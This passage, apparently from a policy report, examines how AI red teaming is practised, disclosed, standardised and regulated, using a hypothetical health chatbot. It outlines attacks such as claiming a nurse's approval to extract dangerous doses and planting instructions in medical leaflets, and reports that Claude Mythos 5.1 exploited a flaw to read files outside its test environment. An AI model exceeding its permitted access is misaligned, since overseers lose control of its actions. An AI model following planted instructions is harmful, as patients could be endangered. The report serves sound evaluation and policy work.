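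Eleven of the interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. In the published literature, programs carry out most of the attacks, because researchers publish new methods and a new method is usually a program. But everyday testing at a company may be closer to typing questions into a chat window. The tools have improved since these interviews, though, and the largest developers now use them on a vast scale.

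Testers who work beside the developers may also look in the wrong places. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to search where those colleagues expect an attack. Bringing in outsiders could help, but they need time to learn how the system works, and several of Singh and colleagues' interviewees thought that testers without this knowledge struggle to know where to begin.

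### Late tests and unwelcome results

Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, once other checks were complete. By then testers know what the product is for. One interviewee's team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because doing so after every small change in settings would be too expensive and would slow the developers' experiments. If a developer publishes a model's weights, testing before release is also the last chance to prevent harm, since nobody can recall the copies.

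An expert in auditing algorithms objected to this timing because testers before release have to imagine how people will use a product, so they can't know which failures will matter. For example, an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman does little harm if nobody asks it for nurses. The expert wanted a second study after release, based on real users. For a health chatbot, that study would be valuable even if the earlier red teaming had gone well, because patients would use the chatbot in ways that no tester had tried.

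Another disadvantage of testing late is that people are less willing to hear about serious problems by then. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described tests just before release. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defending team should win, to save trouble later. In a test of weather-forecasting software, the red team got into the system behind it and paused its sensors. Managers had at first liked the testers' fake disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity. Later they ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to repair the weakness.

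These are the testers' own accounts, and the managers might describe the events differently. Ren and colleagues found their participants through social media and personal referrals, so the study can't show how often such things happen. The incentive the testers describe is plausible, though, because a flaw in the basic design is easy to fix in the first month but may delay the whole product if it is found in the last.

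Some of the interviewees tested mainly to satisfy regulators. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said his team discussed only the keywords assigned to it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant on safety, "but we'll aim to be the second least", because regulators would then probably leave it alone. China's content rules make keyword lists unusually important, but any standard in the form of a checklist could produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

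A company may also not act on the problems that testing finds. All six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review revealed risky behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems well enough, but they often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell. According to the review, an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power to block the release. The exercises all date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how the leading developers decide now.

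### Tests that stop at the model

Majumdar and colleagues think that even well-run red-teaming exercises usually focus too narrowly on getting bad answers out of a model and neglect the software, people and decisions around it. They want red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and whom the product might hurt. During design, it would look at how the components might interact badly and how users might come to rely too much on the system.

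At the health-advice company, a red team of this kind could have asked in the first month whether the chatbot should discuss doses at all. Later it could have asked who was allowed to edit the medical leaflets, since an attacker who could edit them might plant instructions there. Neither question requires a jailbreak, and the answers might prevent more harm than another week of trying to trick the chatbot.

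This is an argument, not a survey, and it is too sweeping as a description of current practice. Prompt-injection tests of agents already cover the tools and documents that a model uses. The claim is more convincing about organisations, because the late tests that Ren and colleagues heard about leave no room to question whether a product is a good idea. Such a broad definition also makes testing harder to verify. An outsider can check whether a company ran 500 attacks, but it is much harder to check whether people at a meeting seriously challenged the product's assumptions or just politely agreed.

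### What developers disclose

Outsiders rarely see the tests, so they depend on what companies publish. In the 2024 review, only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one organisation released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None of the six reported its complete cost. Feffer and colleagues accept that publishing attacks can help criminals, but that doesn't justify withholding the cost or which risks nobody tested.

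Reuel, Chim and colleagues published a far larger count, *Evaluation Cards*, in June 2026. They built a tool that collects published test results and shows which details are missing, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a good report should contain.

Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these details and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so it could not be compared with another. Of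 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 showed a disagreement above the study's 5% threshold, which makes no allowance for chance.

In the same study, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. This figure may be too low, because the tool takes much of that documentation from a separate collection of records, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record there. Some benchmarks' makers may therefore have written documentation that the tool missed. The study also covers benchmarks of every kind, most of which involve no attacker, and reports of adversarial tests need even more detail.

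Developers describe their adversarial tests mainly in system cards, which vary a lot in length. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies mentioned tests without giving the results, so even a long card can leave out figures that readers need. In *GPT 5.5*, he later called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. These are one commentator's impressions.

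Cards from 2026 describe a great deal of work, in terms that are hard to compare:

| | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Experts, external testers and automated attackers | Internal and external testers, and OpenAI's newest automated attackers | Includes at least one external partner |
| Effort or method | Over 700,000 GPU hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks | New rounds of automated attacks, plus reruns of jailbreaks from earlier tests | Monitoring of the model's use as well as external testing |
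| Findings or follow-up | Testing continues after release; OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again | Much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | The partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment |

OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 is the most specific statement of effort. It is given in hours on a standard chip and amounts to about 80 years on a single chip. That is a substantial effort, but computing time doesn't measure how many attacks the program tried or how good they were, and it can't be compared with the hours a human expert works. A competitor that used half as much computing time with a better attacking program might have tested more thoroughly.

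The reruns that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra are effectively a static test set. When testing continues indefinitely after release, as with GPT-5.6, a stopping rule has to specify how much testing a company must do before the product goes on sale and which later findings would make it withdraw the product.

Anthropic rated the Mythos 5.1 incident as low in severity and said it reported the incident for transparency. But a buyer cannot compare Mythos 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra from a single incident.

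### Access for outside evaluators

An outside tester with an ordinary customer's access may not know which model is answering. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card, filters on Claude Fable 5 detect requests related to cyberattacks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because of Anthropic's safeguards. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to another model was 100%. A score from that test would fairly measure what customers get, since their requests go through the same filters, but it would be misleading about what the underlying model could do if someone removed or evaded the filters.

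Two developers have since given some evaluators much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

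This addresses part of the problem that Feffer and colleagues identified, because outsiders can now see evidence that used to stay with internal teams. They still cannot stop a release. Anthropic likened METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. A company's request to delay a report is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree, and millions of people may already be using the model by the time the report appears.

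### Whether the industry has a custom

Some testing practices are now common enough among leading developers that leaving them out would look odd. Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all carried out some form of red teaming by 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic now use outside testers as well as their own, and they and Google publish some account of their tests when they release a major model. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories and other experts, 98% of whom agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before releasing powerful models. The survey measured what respondents thought companies should do, which may differ from what companies are willing to fund.

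The agreement does not extend to the details that would show how much testing is enough. The length of exercises, the testers' skills, their access, the information in system cards and the evaluators' right to publish all differ, sometimes within one company. So there is probably a custom of doing adversarial testing, involving outsiders and publishing something about it, but the evidence doesn't establish one for how many attempts to make, how to judge the answers or when to stop. The injured patient's lawyers could use the custom of testing to criticise a company that had done no red teaming, but it would not help them much in arguing that one week of testing was too short.

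It is also unclear whether the health-advice company belongs in the same group as OpenAI. A firm that adapts another company's model can't spend 700,000 GPU hours on testing, and much less is known about what firms of its size do. The interviews in China include a few examples, such as a psychological-therapy service whose engineers doubled as red teamers and arranged for a counsellor to step in when a test user showed signs of distress. If small teams of juniors working from a list were typical, that would also be a custom, whatever weight a court gave it, and the company's week of red teaming might compare fairly well with it.

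None of these studies could settle the matter, because none drew a random sample of companies or inspected their private test records. People in interviews choose what to reveal, and the unhappiest testers may be the most willing to talk. Published documents have the opposite bias, since companies decide what goes into them, and a company may have run tests that it doesn't mention. A better study would choose companies at random from those selling similar products, and compare their test logs, budgets and release decisions. Few companies would volunteer, so the most detailed evidence may come from lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to hand over its records.

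## What published and draft standards say

The health-advice company can't learn from its competitors whether one week of red teaming was too little, so it might look for a standard instead. By December 2026 it could consult two recent consensus standards that deal with testing AI systems, several drafts, and guides from governments and security organisations. Most of these documents set out the steps of a good test but largely leave testers to decide how many attacks to try and how many failures to accept.

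### ISO and IEC's series on testing AI

The most directly relevant project is the ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025). An AI committee and a software engineering committee wrote Part 2 together as an overview of the subject. ISO/IEC published it in November 2025 and sells it for 159 Swiss francs. Part 2 is a technical specification, a format ISO uses when a subject is still developing and experts may not be ready to agree on a full international standard.

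Part 2 mainly explains how to apply an older series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, which covers the testing of any kind of software. The older series has separate documents on concepts, processes, documentation and test design techniques, and Part 2 adopts those on processes and documentation as part of its own requirements. The processes work at three levels: the whole organisation, the management of a round of testing, and the running of the tests. Testers can write their inputs in advance or decide what to try as they go, so the series allows both static test sets and red teaming.

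The method starts from risks, so the health-advice company would list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each problem was, and choose its tests accordingly. A dangerous dose would come near the top of the list, so the company would plan tests for it and record the results. But if nobody there had thought of a patient claiming a nurse's approval, the company could follow the whole process without testing for that.

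Part 2 also discusses coverage measures, which show how much of something has been tested. For ordinary software, one such measure is the share of the program's instructions that ran during testing. A chatbot's testers can count how many of their listed risks they have tested, but they have no list of everything a patient might type.

Part 7 will deal with red teaming. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, when drafting begins. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, and national members have to vote on the text before publication. The planned document applies to every type of AI and covers definitions, risks, ways of attacking, how to plan, carry out and report an exercise, and where red teaming belongs in a system's life cycle. Its methods will follow the 29119 series "as appropriate", which allows testers to depart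 from a script when they need to.

According to their scope statements, Part 7 contains only guidance, while Parts 2 and 8 also contain requirements. ISO uses "requirement" to mean something an organisation must do before it can claim to conform. If the final text keeps to this scope, a company could ignore much of Part 7 without breaching a requirement.

Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and produce text, including the health-advice chatbot. Singapore proposed it, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, which reports on a meeting that Singapore hosted in April 2026 for more than 35 national standards bodies and over 250 experts. In June, ISO/IEC still had the standard at stage 20.00, with a draft from the working group, so it was further from ready than the announcement might suggest.

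According to ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 8, current methods of assessing these systems are fragmented, and developers are asking for standardisation. Part 8 is meant to make results reproducible and easier to compare, but the proposal says it won't contain quantities, such as a "minimum number of prompts". Two laboratories could therefore conform to Part 8 and still report very different rates for the same system because they counted attempts differently. The drafters could solve much of this without choosing a minimum, by requiring each laboratory to state how many prompts and attempts it used and how it counted them.

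The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker works out details of that data from the model's answers. An instruction hidden in a medical leaflet seems to fall between the included and excluded attacks, because an outsider puts it in a document but it reaches the model as part of a prompt. Whether the final text covers this attack matters a good deal for a chatbot that relies on a library of leaflets.

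### ETSI's security standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is much further along, as ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. ETSI (2026) announced it publicly a month later, explaining that AI needs its own security standard because it brings risks that traditional software doesn't, such as data poisoning and hidden instructions.

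Because it is a full European Standard, national standards bodies had to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard by 30 September 2026. It remains voluntary for companies.

The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and Principle 9 is about testing. HackerOne, a company that sells red teaming, says in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and operators are expected to test it again before putting it into use. ETSI encourages both to bring in independent testers who know about AI, but does not require it. Under this principle, the health-advice company couldn't rely only on tests by the developer that licensed the model to it.

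Principle 9 takes up about one of the standard's 16 pages, which leaves little room to describe the test it requires. ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without it, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether 500 questions and a week of trying to trick the system satisfied Principle 9.

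The standard also covers only security. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted input. That definition might cover a patient who invents a nurse's approval, but not a parent who honestly asks about a baby's fever and gets a dangerous answer. A company could therefore meet the standard and still miss the unsafe answers that Draelos and colleagues found with ordinary questions.

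### NIST's two drafts

NIST has one draft that gives testers a common vocabulary and another on measurement. NIST published the vocabulary draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), on 9 November 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102 and is taking comments until 18 December. One co-author is Vassilev, who wrote the proof about guardrails, and another works at the UK AI Security Institute. The draft continues a series of voluntary guidelines that began before chatbots were common. NIST finalised the last edition in 2025.

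The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning involved, when in the system's life the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the heart medicine case, the attacker acts after release, can only send messages, and knows nothing about the model's internals. Someone who hides an instruction in a leaflet also attacks after release but can change a document that the chatbot reads. Two companies that describe their tests in these terms can at least see whether they tested against the same kind of attacker.

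Hamin and colleagues intend the vocabulary to inform other standards and practice guides. It is not a testing method, so a company could name every attack correctly without testing its system against any of them.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is about automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI released the draft for comment on 30 January 2026, and an international group of AI institutes was still citing it six months later.

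A static set of jailbreaks is a kind of benchmark, so much of this advice could apply to one, but the advice was not written for an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. NIST expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. When it invited comments on the draft, it asked which of the practices were established and which were still emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents evidence on how reliably AI agents perform.

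### The international network's guidance

The international group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions the following February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026).

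The document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It expressly excludes red teaming, even when automated, as in a test that counts refusals. It also excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and advice on interpreting results. The network may cover some of these later.

Even so, some of its advice would suit adversarial testing well. It distinguishes how evaluators score answers from how they get them. Evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and judge for every model, but they can vary the prompts, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, and finding out what a model can do requires getting its best performance. Similarly, a fixed attack may fail on one chatbot only because it was developed on another, so it can be fairer to adapt the attack to each chatbot and keep the judge the same.

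An evaluator could then spend a week adapting prompts to one model and an afternoon on the other. The network sensibly recommends that evaluators record every revision, why they made it and how it changed the results. Such a log would show readers how much effort a red team had put into testing each system.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science seems too optimistic about judges. It says that using the same judge ensures that evaluators compare the answers themselves rather than differences in judging. But one judge can make different mistakes on different systems, as in the example of Systems A and B, which were equally safe but got different scores. The network also recommends checking automated scores against human ones on a representative sample. That would reveal the problem only if the evaluator checked a separate sample for each system, because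 averaging across a mixed sample could hide the errors on A and B.

The document also warns that once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they tend to choose things a machine can score, which may not be what they originally wanted to know. With a health chatbot, for example, it is much easier to check whether an answer gives a dose in milligrams than whether a frightened patient would misunderstand it.

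### Guides for people who run red teams

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on 20 October. It covers models, the applications around them, systems that handle images or sound, and agents. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases, and the names of several come straight from computer security. For the health-advice chatbot, they might look like this:

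1. *Planning.* The company decides what the testers may attack and which harms matter most.
2. *Reconnaissance.* The testers find out which model the chatbot uses, what it refuses and where its leaflets come from.
3. *Attack surface mapping.* They list every route by which outside text can reach the model, including the chat window and the library.
4. *Exploitation.* They try the routes, for example by claiming a nurse's approval or planting an instruction in a leaflet.
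5. *Persistence.* They check whether a successful attack lasts, as a planted instruction would if it stayed in the library and affected the next patient.
6. *Impact assessment.* A pharmacist works out what would happen to someone who took the dose.
7. *Reporting.* The testers write up how they got each result, so that a developer can reproduce it.
8. *Remediation.* The company fixes the faults.

The fifth phase would catch attacks that testers miss when they reset the system after every task. OWASP also stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. No national bodies have to vote on a manual, so it is easier to revise than a consensus standard but has less formal authority.

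Japan's government published its own guide earlier, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). The current English version dates from 31 March 2025. The guide numbers its steps. According to the contents of the previous edition, testers first develop attack scenarios and try individual prompts, then turn the results into attack texts and procedures for the scenarios, and finally run these against the entire system.

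Testing in this order is useful for a company that adapts someone else's model. At the health-advice company, a tester could first learn which stories get the bare model to give a dose, then check whether they still work once the filters and leaflets are in place. The tester should report the two results separately, because many attacks that succeed on the bare model may fail on the finished chatbot. A tester who tries only the attacks that worked on the bare model could also miss weaknesses that the leaflets introduce.

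### Accrediting testers and grading systems

Buyers who can't assess a test might prefer to assess the firm that runs it. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits companies for security testing, now also accredits firms that test AI. This accreditation covers the firm and its people, so it is evidence that the testers were competent, but it doesn't certify the AI system they tested. OWASP has published criteria that buyers can use to compare red-teaming providers and their tools.

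Competence is hard to examine, however. A security certificate wouldn't show that a tester knows what patients say to pharmacists. The health-advice company might do better with one accredited security tester and two pharmacists than with three accredited testers.

Benchmark programmes grade the product itself. MLCommons, an industry consortium that has long run speed tests for AI hardware, released AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts hidden so that developers can't train on them, and uses automated judges to decide which answers break its rules. A later benchmark in the programme measures how much worse a system does when harmful requests are phrased as jailbreaks.

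AILuminate is unusual in grading systems on a scale, from "poor" to "excellent". Most grades depend on how a system compares with a reference made from openly available models. For "excellent", fewer than one answer in a thousand may break the rules, and no system in the first round of results earned that grade. On a test of 12,000 prompts, that allows fewer than 12 bad answers, so the grade depends as heavily on an accurate judge as the one-in-a-thousand rule for the health chatbot would.

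Grading systems relative to a reference lets MLCommons avoid arguing over how much danger is acceptable, but it doesn't settle the question. "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference, and a patient has no reason to care how safe the reference is. An unchanged system's grade could also fall if MLCommons adopted a safer reference.

NIST has started a programme that also tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It begins with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, a fixed test is still not adaptive when its questions are hidden from developers.

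### Whether the documents are converging

The table sorts the documents by what they aim to standardise. A dash means the subject is not one of a document's main stated aims, though the document may mention it briefly.

| Document and status | Vocabulary | Process | Measurement | Reporting | Competence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Part 2, published | Yes | Risk-based, from the 29119 series | Coverage measures | Test documentation | — | — |
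| ISO/IEC Part 7, draft | Yes | Planning and running a red team | — | Findings | — | — |
| ISO/IEC Part 8, draft | Yes | Red teaming and benchmarks | Analysis of results, no set quantities | Documentation | — | — |
| ETSI EN 304 223, published | Yes | Testing before release and before use | — | Records of data, models and prompts | Encourages independent testers | — |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Glossary | Running benchmarks | Yes, for benchmarks | Yes | — | — |
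| Hamin and colleagues, draft | Yes | — | — | — | — | — |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published | Yes | Running existing tests | Yes, without red teaming | Log of revisions | — | — |
| OWASP manual, published | — | Eight phases | Stresses measurable outcomes | Yes | Separate criteria for providers | — |
| Japan AI Safety Institute guide, published | Yes | Numbered steps | — | Yes | — | — |
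| CREST accreditation, running | — | — | — | — | Yes | For firms, not systems |
| AILuminate, running | Hazard categories | — | Hidden prompts and automated judges | Grades | — | Five grades |

The documents largely agree on process. *AI security testing*, a separate OWASP guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, tells testers to define the scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop attack scenarios, run the tests and assess the risks. Japan's guide includes nearly all of these steps, and Part 7 is due to cover much the same process. The documents differ mainly in how much they take from computer security. OWASP's reconnaissance and persistence phases assume an intruder, so they make less sense when the user is a patient who simply wants a number.

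This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents draw on one another. The proposal for Part 8 cites Japan's guide and joint tests by government institutes. ETSI built its standard on earlier UK and US government guidance and lists OWASP and NIST documents as references. The network built its guidance on NIST's draft. So the agreement may partly reflect a small group of people reading each other's work, and it doesn't show that several groups tried different processes and found this one worked best.

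Steps this general are also easy to agree on, because almost any careful test involves deciding what to test, testing it and writing down the result. The health-advice company could probably describe its 500 questions and its week of trying to trick the system under the same headings afterwards.

Guidance on measurement is also converging, but mostly for tests without an adaptive attacker. NIST and the network give similar advice on choosing a benchmark, keeping the scoring constant and reporting the settings. The network's detailed rules exclude red teaming, and the documents about red teaming contain few rules for measuring it. Nobody has yet published a consensus standard for how a red team should count attempts, check its judge separately on each system or decide when to stop.

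Standards have barely begun to agree on thresholds. Only AILuminate grades systems by their failure rates, and its grades apply to its own prompts. A hospital couldn't apply AILuminate's threshold of "fewer than one in a thousand" to the pharmacists' conversations, because the testers there are deliberately looking for the worst case.

### The argument over early standardisation

The best reason to write standards now is that Reuel and colleagues found few published results that include the basic details needed to repeat the test. A standard could require companies to report details such as the temperature setting or the number of attempts without waiting for anyone to discover a better attack. Each year without such a rule adds results that later researchers won't be able to compare.

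Small companies and outside evaluators would also benefit. OpenAI has the resources to invent its own methods, but a new evaluator needs something to start from, and the network wrote its guidance partly for new evaluators. Without a public document, small firms will probably copy whatever the largest developers publish about themselves. Waiting could therefore give those developers more influence, because they would set the method without a committee or a vote.

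One argument for waiting is that the formal process is slow. Part 7 was still in drafting 16 months after ISO and IEC registered it. In that time, Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on 12 defences, and Anthropic released Petri and handed it over to another organisation. ETSI's standard was already slightly out of date when ETSI adopted it in December 2025, because its references listed the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, which NIST had replaced. This did little harm because nobody has to use those references to conform, but an outdated list of compulsory attacks would do far more.

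The proposal for Part 8 could entrench current practice. It limits red teaming to prompts because that is how governments and companies mainly do it today. That was a fair description of work on chatbots, but more and more systems now act through tools. A standard for text inputs and outputs doesn't naturally cover an agent that answers politely while deleting a file. Another part can cover agents later, but in the meantime buyers may assume that a system tested under Part 8 is safe to connect to their email.

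ISO reviews technical specifications after three years at most, more often than full international standards. This partly addresses the worry that a standard would freeze testing methods. Three years is soon enough for definitions and reporting rules, but a list of attacks or a choice of judge would need a separate document that could be updated several times a year.

Another worry is that standards favour the companies already on top. Writing them takes years of unpaid meetings, which are a small expense for a large developer. ETSI's standard cites frameworks by Google, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI. It also cites governments and nonprofits, but no small company like the one selling health advice. These citations don't prove that the large companies shaped the requirements.

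Governments have their own interests. NIST states that CAISI takes part in the international network to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will keep advocating for US interests there. Singapore's proposal for Part 8 mentions Moonshot, a testing tool developed in Singapore, as an example of existing practice. These interests do not make the technical advice wrong, but they mean that a method can end up in a standard because its sponsor supplied a draft, before anyone has compared it with the alternatives.

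How much a standard favours large companies depends mostly on what it requires. A standard that required hundreds of thousands of hours of computing time, or an accredited firm for every release, would protect the largest developers from competition. A rule that companies must disclose how they tested would take the health-advice company perhaps a day to follow. It could even help the company, because a hospital could compare its chatbot with a famous competitor's on testing as well as reputation. The company might not welcome the comparison, since the hospital would learn that five employees spent one week on the testing and none of them was a pharmacist.

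## What legislation requires, and whether compliance limits liability

The health-advice company doesn't have to follow any of these standards unless a law or contract requires it to. Legislatures have begun to require AI testing, but most of these requirements apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Other laws govern who pays when an AI system injures somebody, and a company may still have to pay even if it did all the testing the law required.

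### The duty to test in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty to carry out adversarial testing. It covers providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which can do many kinds of task and are advanced enough to pose large-scale risks, for instance to public health or security. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the text, providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

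Article 55 requires adversarial testing to follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art, but hardly any such protocols exist, and the two requirements conflict to some extent. A provider that ran only a standardised list of attacks would fall short of the state of the art, which now includes adapting attacks to each defence. If it instead invented new attacks for every model, it would have no standardised protocol to point to. Article 55 doesn't specify how to reconcile the two, though a provider could standardise how it counts and reports results while keeping its attacks up to date.

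The health-advice company almost certainly has no duty under Article 55, because it adapts a model that someone else developed. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This disclosure would not have helped the patient with the heart medicine, who presumably already knew that the chatbot was AI.

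### How the Code of Practice fills the gap

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55. The independent experts who led the drafting say they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, in a statement that accompanies the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

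Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out how providers should evaluate a model before release. An evaluation needs *internal validity*, meaning the result is accurate for the test set-up, and *external validity*, meaning it also holds outside the test. It must also be *reproducible*, so that someone using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Providers can support internal validity by rerunning tests under different conditions, inspecting transcripts, keeping test questions out of the training data and reporting how often human graders agree. They can show reproducibility by securely giving their data and code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An official could then check a test without the provider publishing working attacks.

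The appendix also requires at least state-of-the-art *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks or further training that removes the safeguards. They should have suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the provider searched early and could not appoint anyone.

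This is far more demanding than the health-advice company's week of testing. But the appendix sets no minimum number of attempts, no rule for counting successes and no pass mark, and providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. It repeatedly calls for the "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice, but this is hard to check because there is no agreed best practice.

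The drafters define outsiders who might steal a model as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The requirement to match likely misusers is much vaguer. A similar definition of a jailbreaker, with a stated number of people, hours and queries, would let two providers test against the same attacker.

The Code's drafters made rigour a commitment while researchers were still working out what it means for model evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from psychology, economics and other fields that may promote validity and reproducibility. It focuses on benchmarks and studies of how much AI improves people's performance at a task. RAND describes the science of these evaluations as nascent, so a provider could follow the Code in good faith and still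 choose a method that researchers later reject.

### What the presumption of conformity covers

EU product law normally fills gaps like this with *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider that follows such a standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity* once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Regulators then presume that the provider complies with the Act's duties as far as the standard covers them, so the provider doesn't have to argue from scratch that its method was good enough.

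No provider can use this presumption for Article 55 yet. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standards being prepared concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for sorting job applications. Under *Article 41*, the Commission can also adopt *common specifications*, official technical rules that carry the same presumption. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code does not carry the presumption. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

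The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, but this did not close the gap. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission must now request further standards without undue delay, but only for the high-risk rules. The Commission must also assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Article 55 and publish its view of the codes' adequacy. The rewritten paragraph omits the Commission's original power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

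Even a harmonised standard would create a presumption only of compliance with the AI Act, so a court hearing an injured person's claim would not have to conclude that the product was safe.

### Duties that the lack of standards delayed

The Omnibus also changed several dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) sets out the new timetable for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review.

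| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of the most advanced models | Applies from 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

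The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. Stand-alone systems got another 16 months to comply, and those in regulated products got another year. The lack of standards has therefore made testing duties harder to comply with and helped to postpone them.

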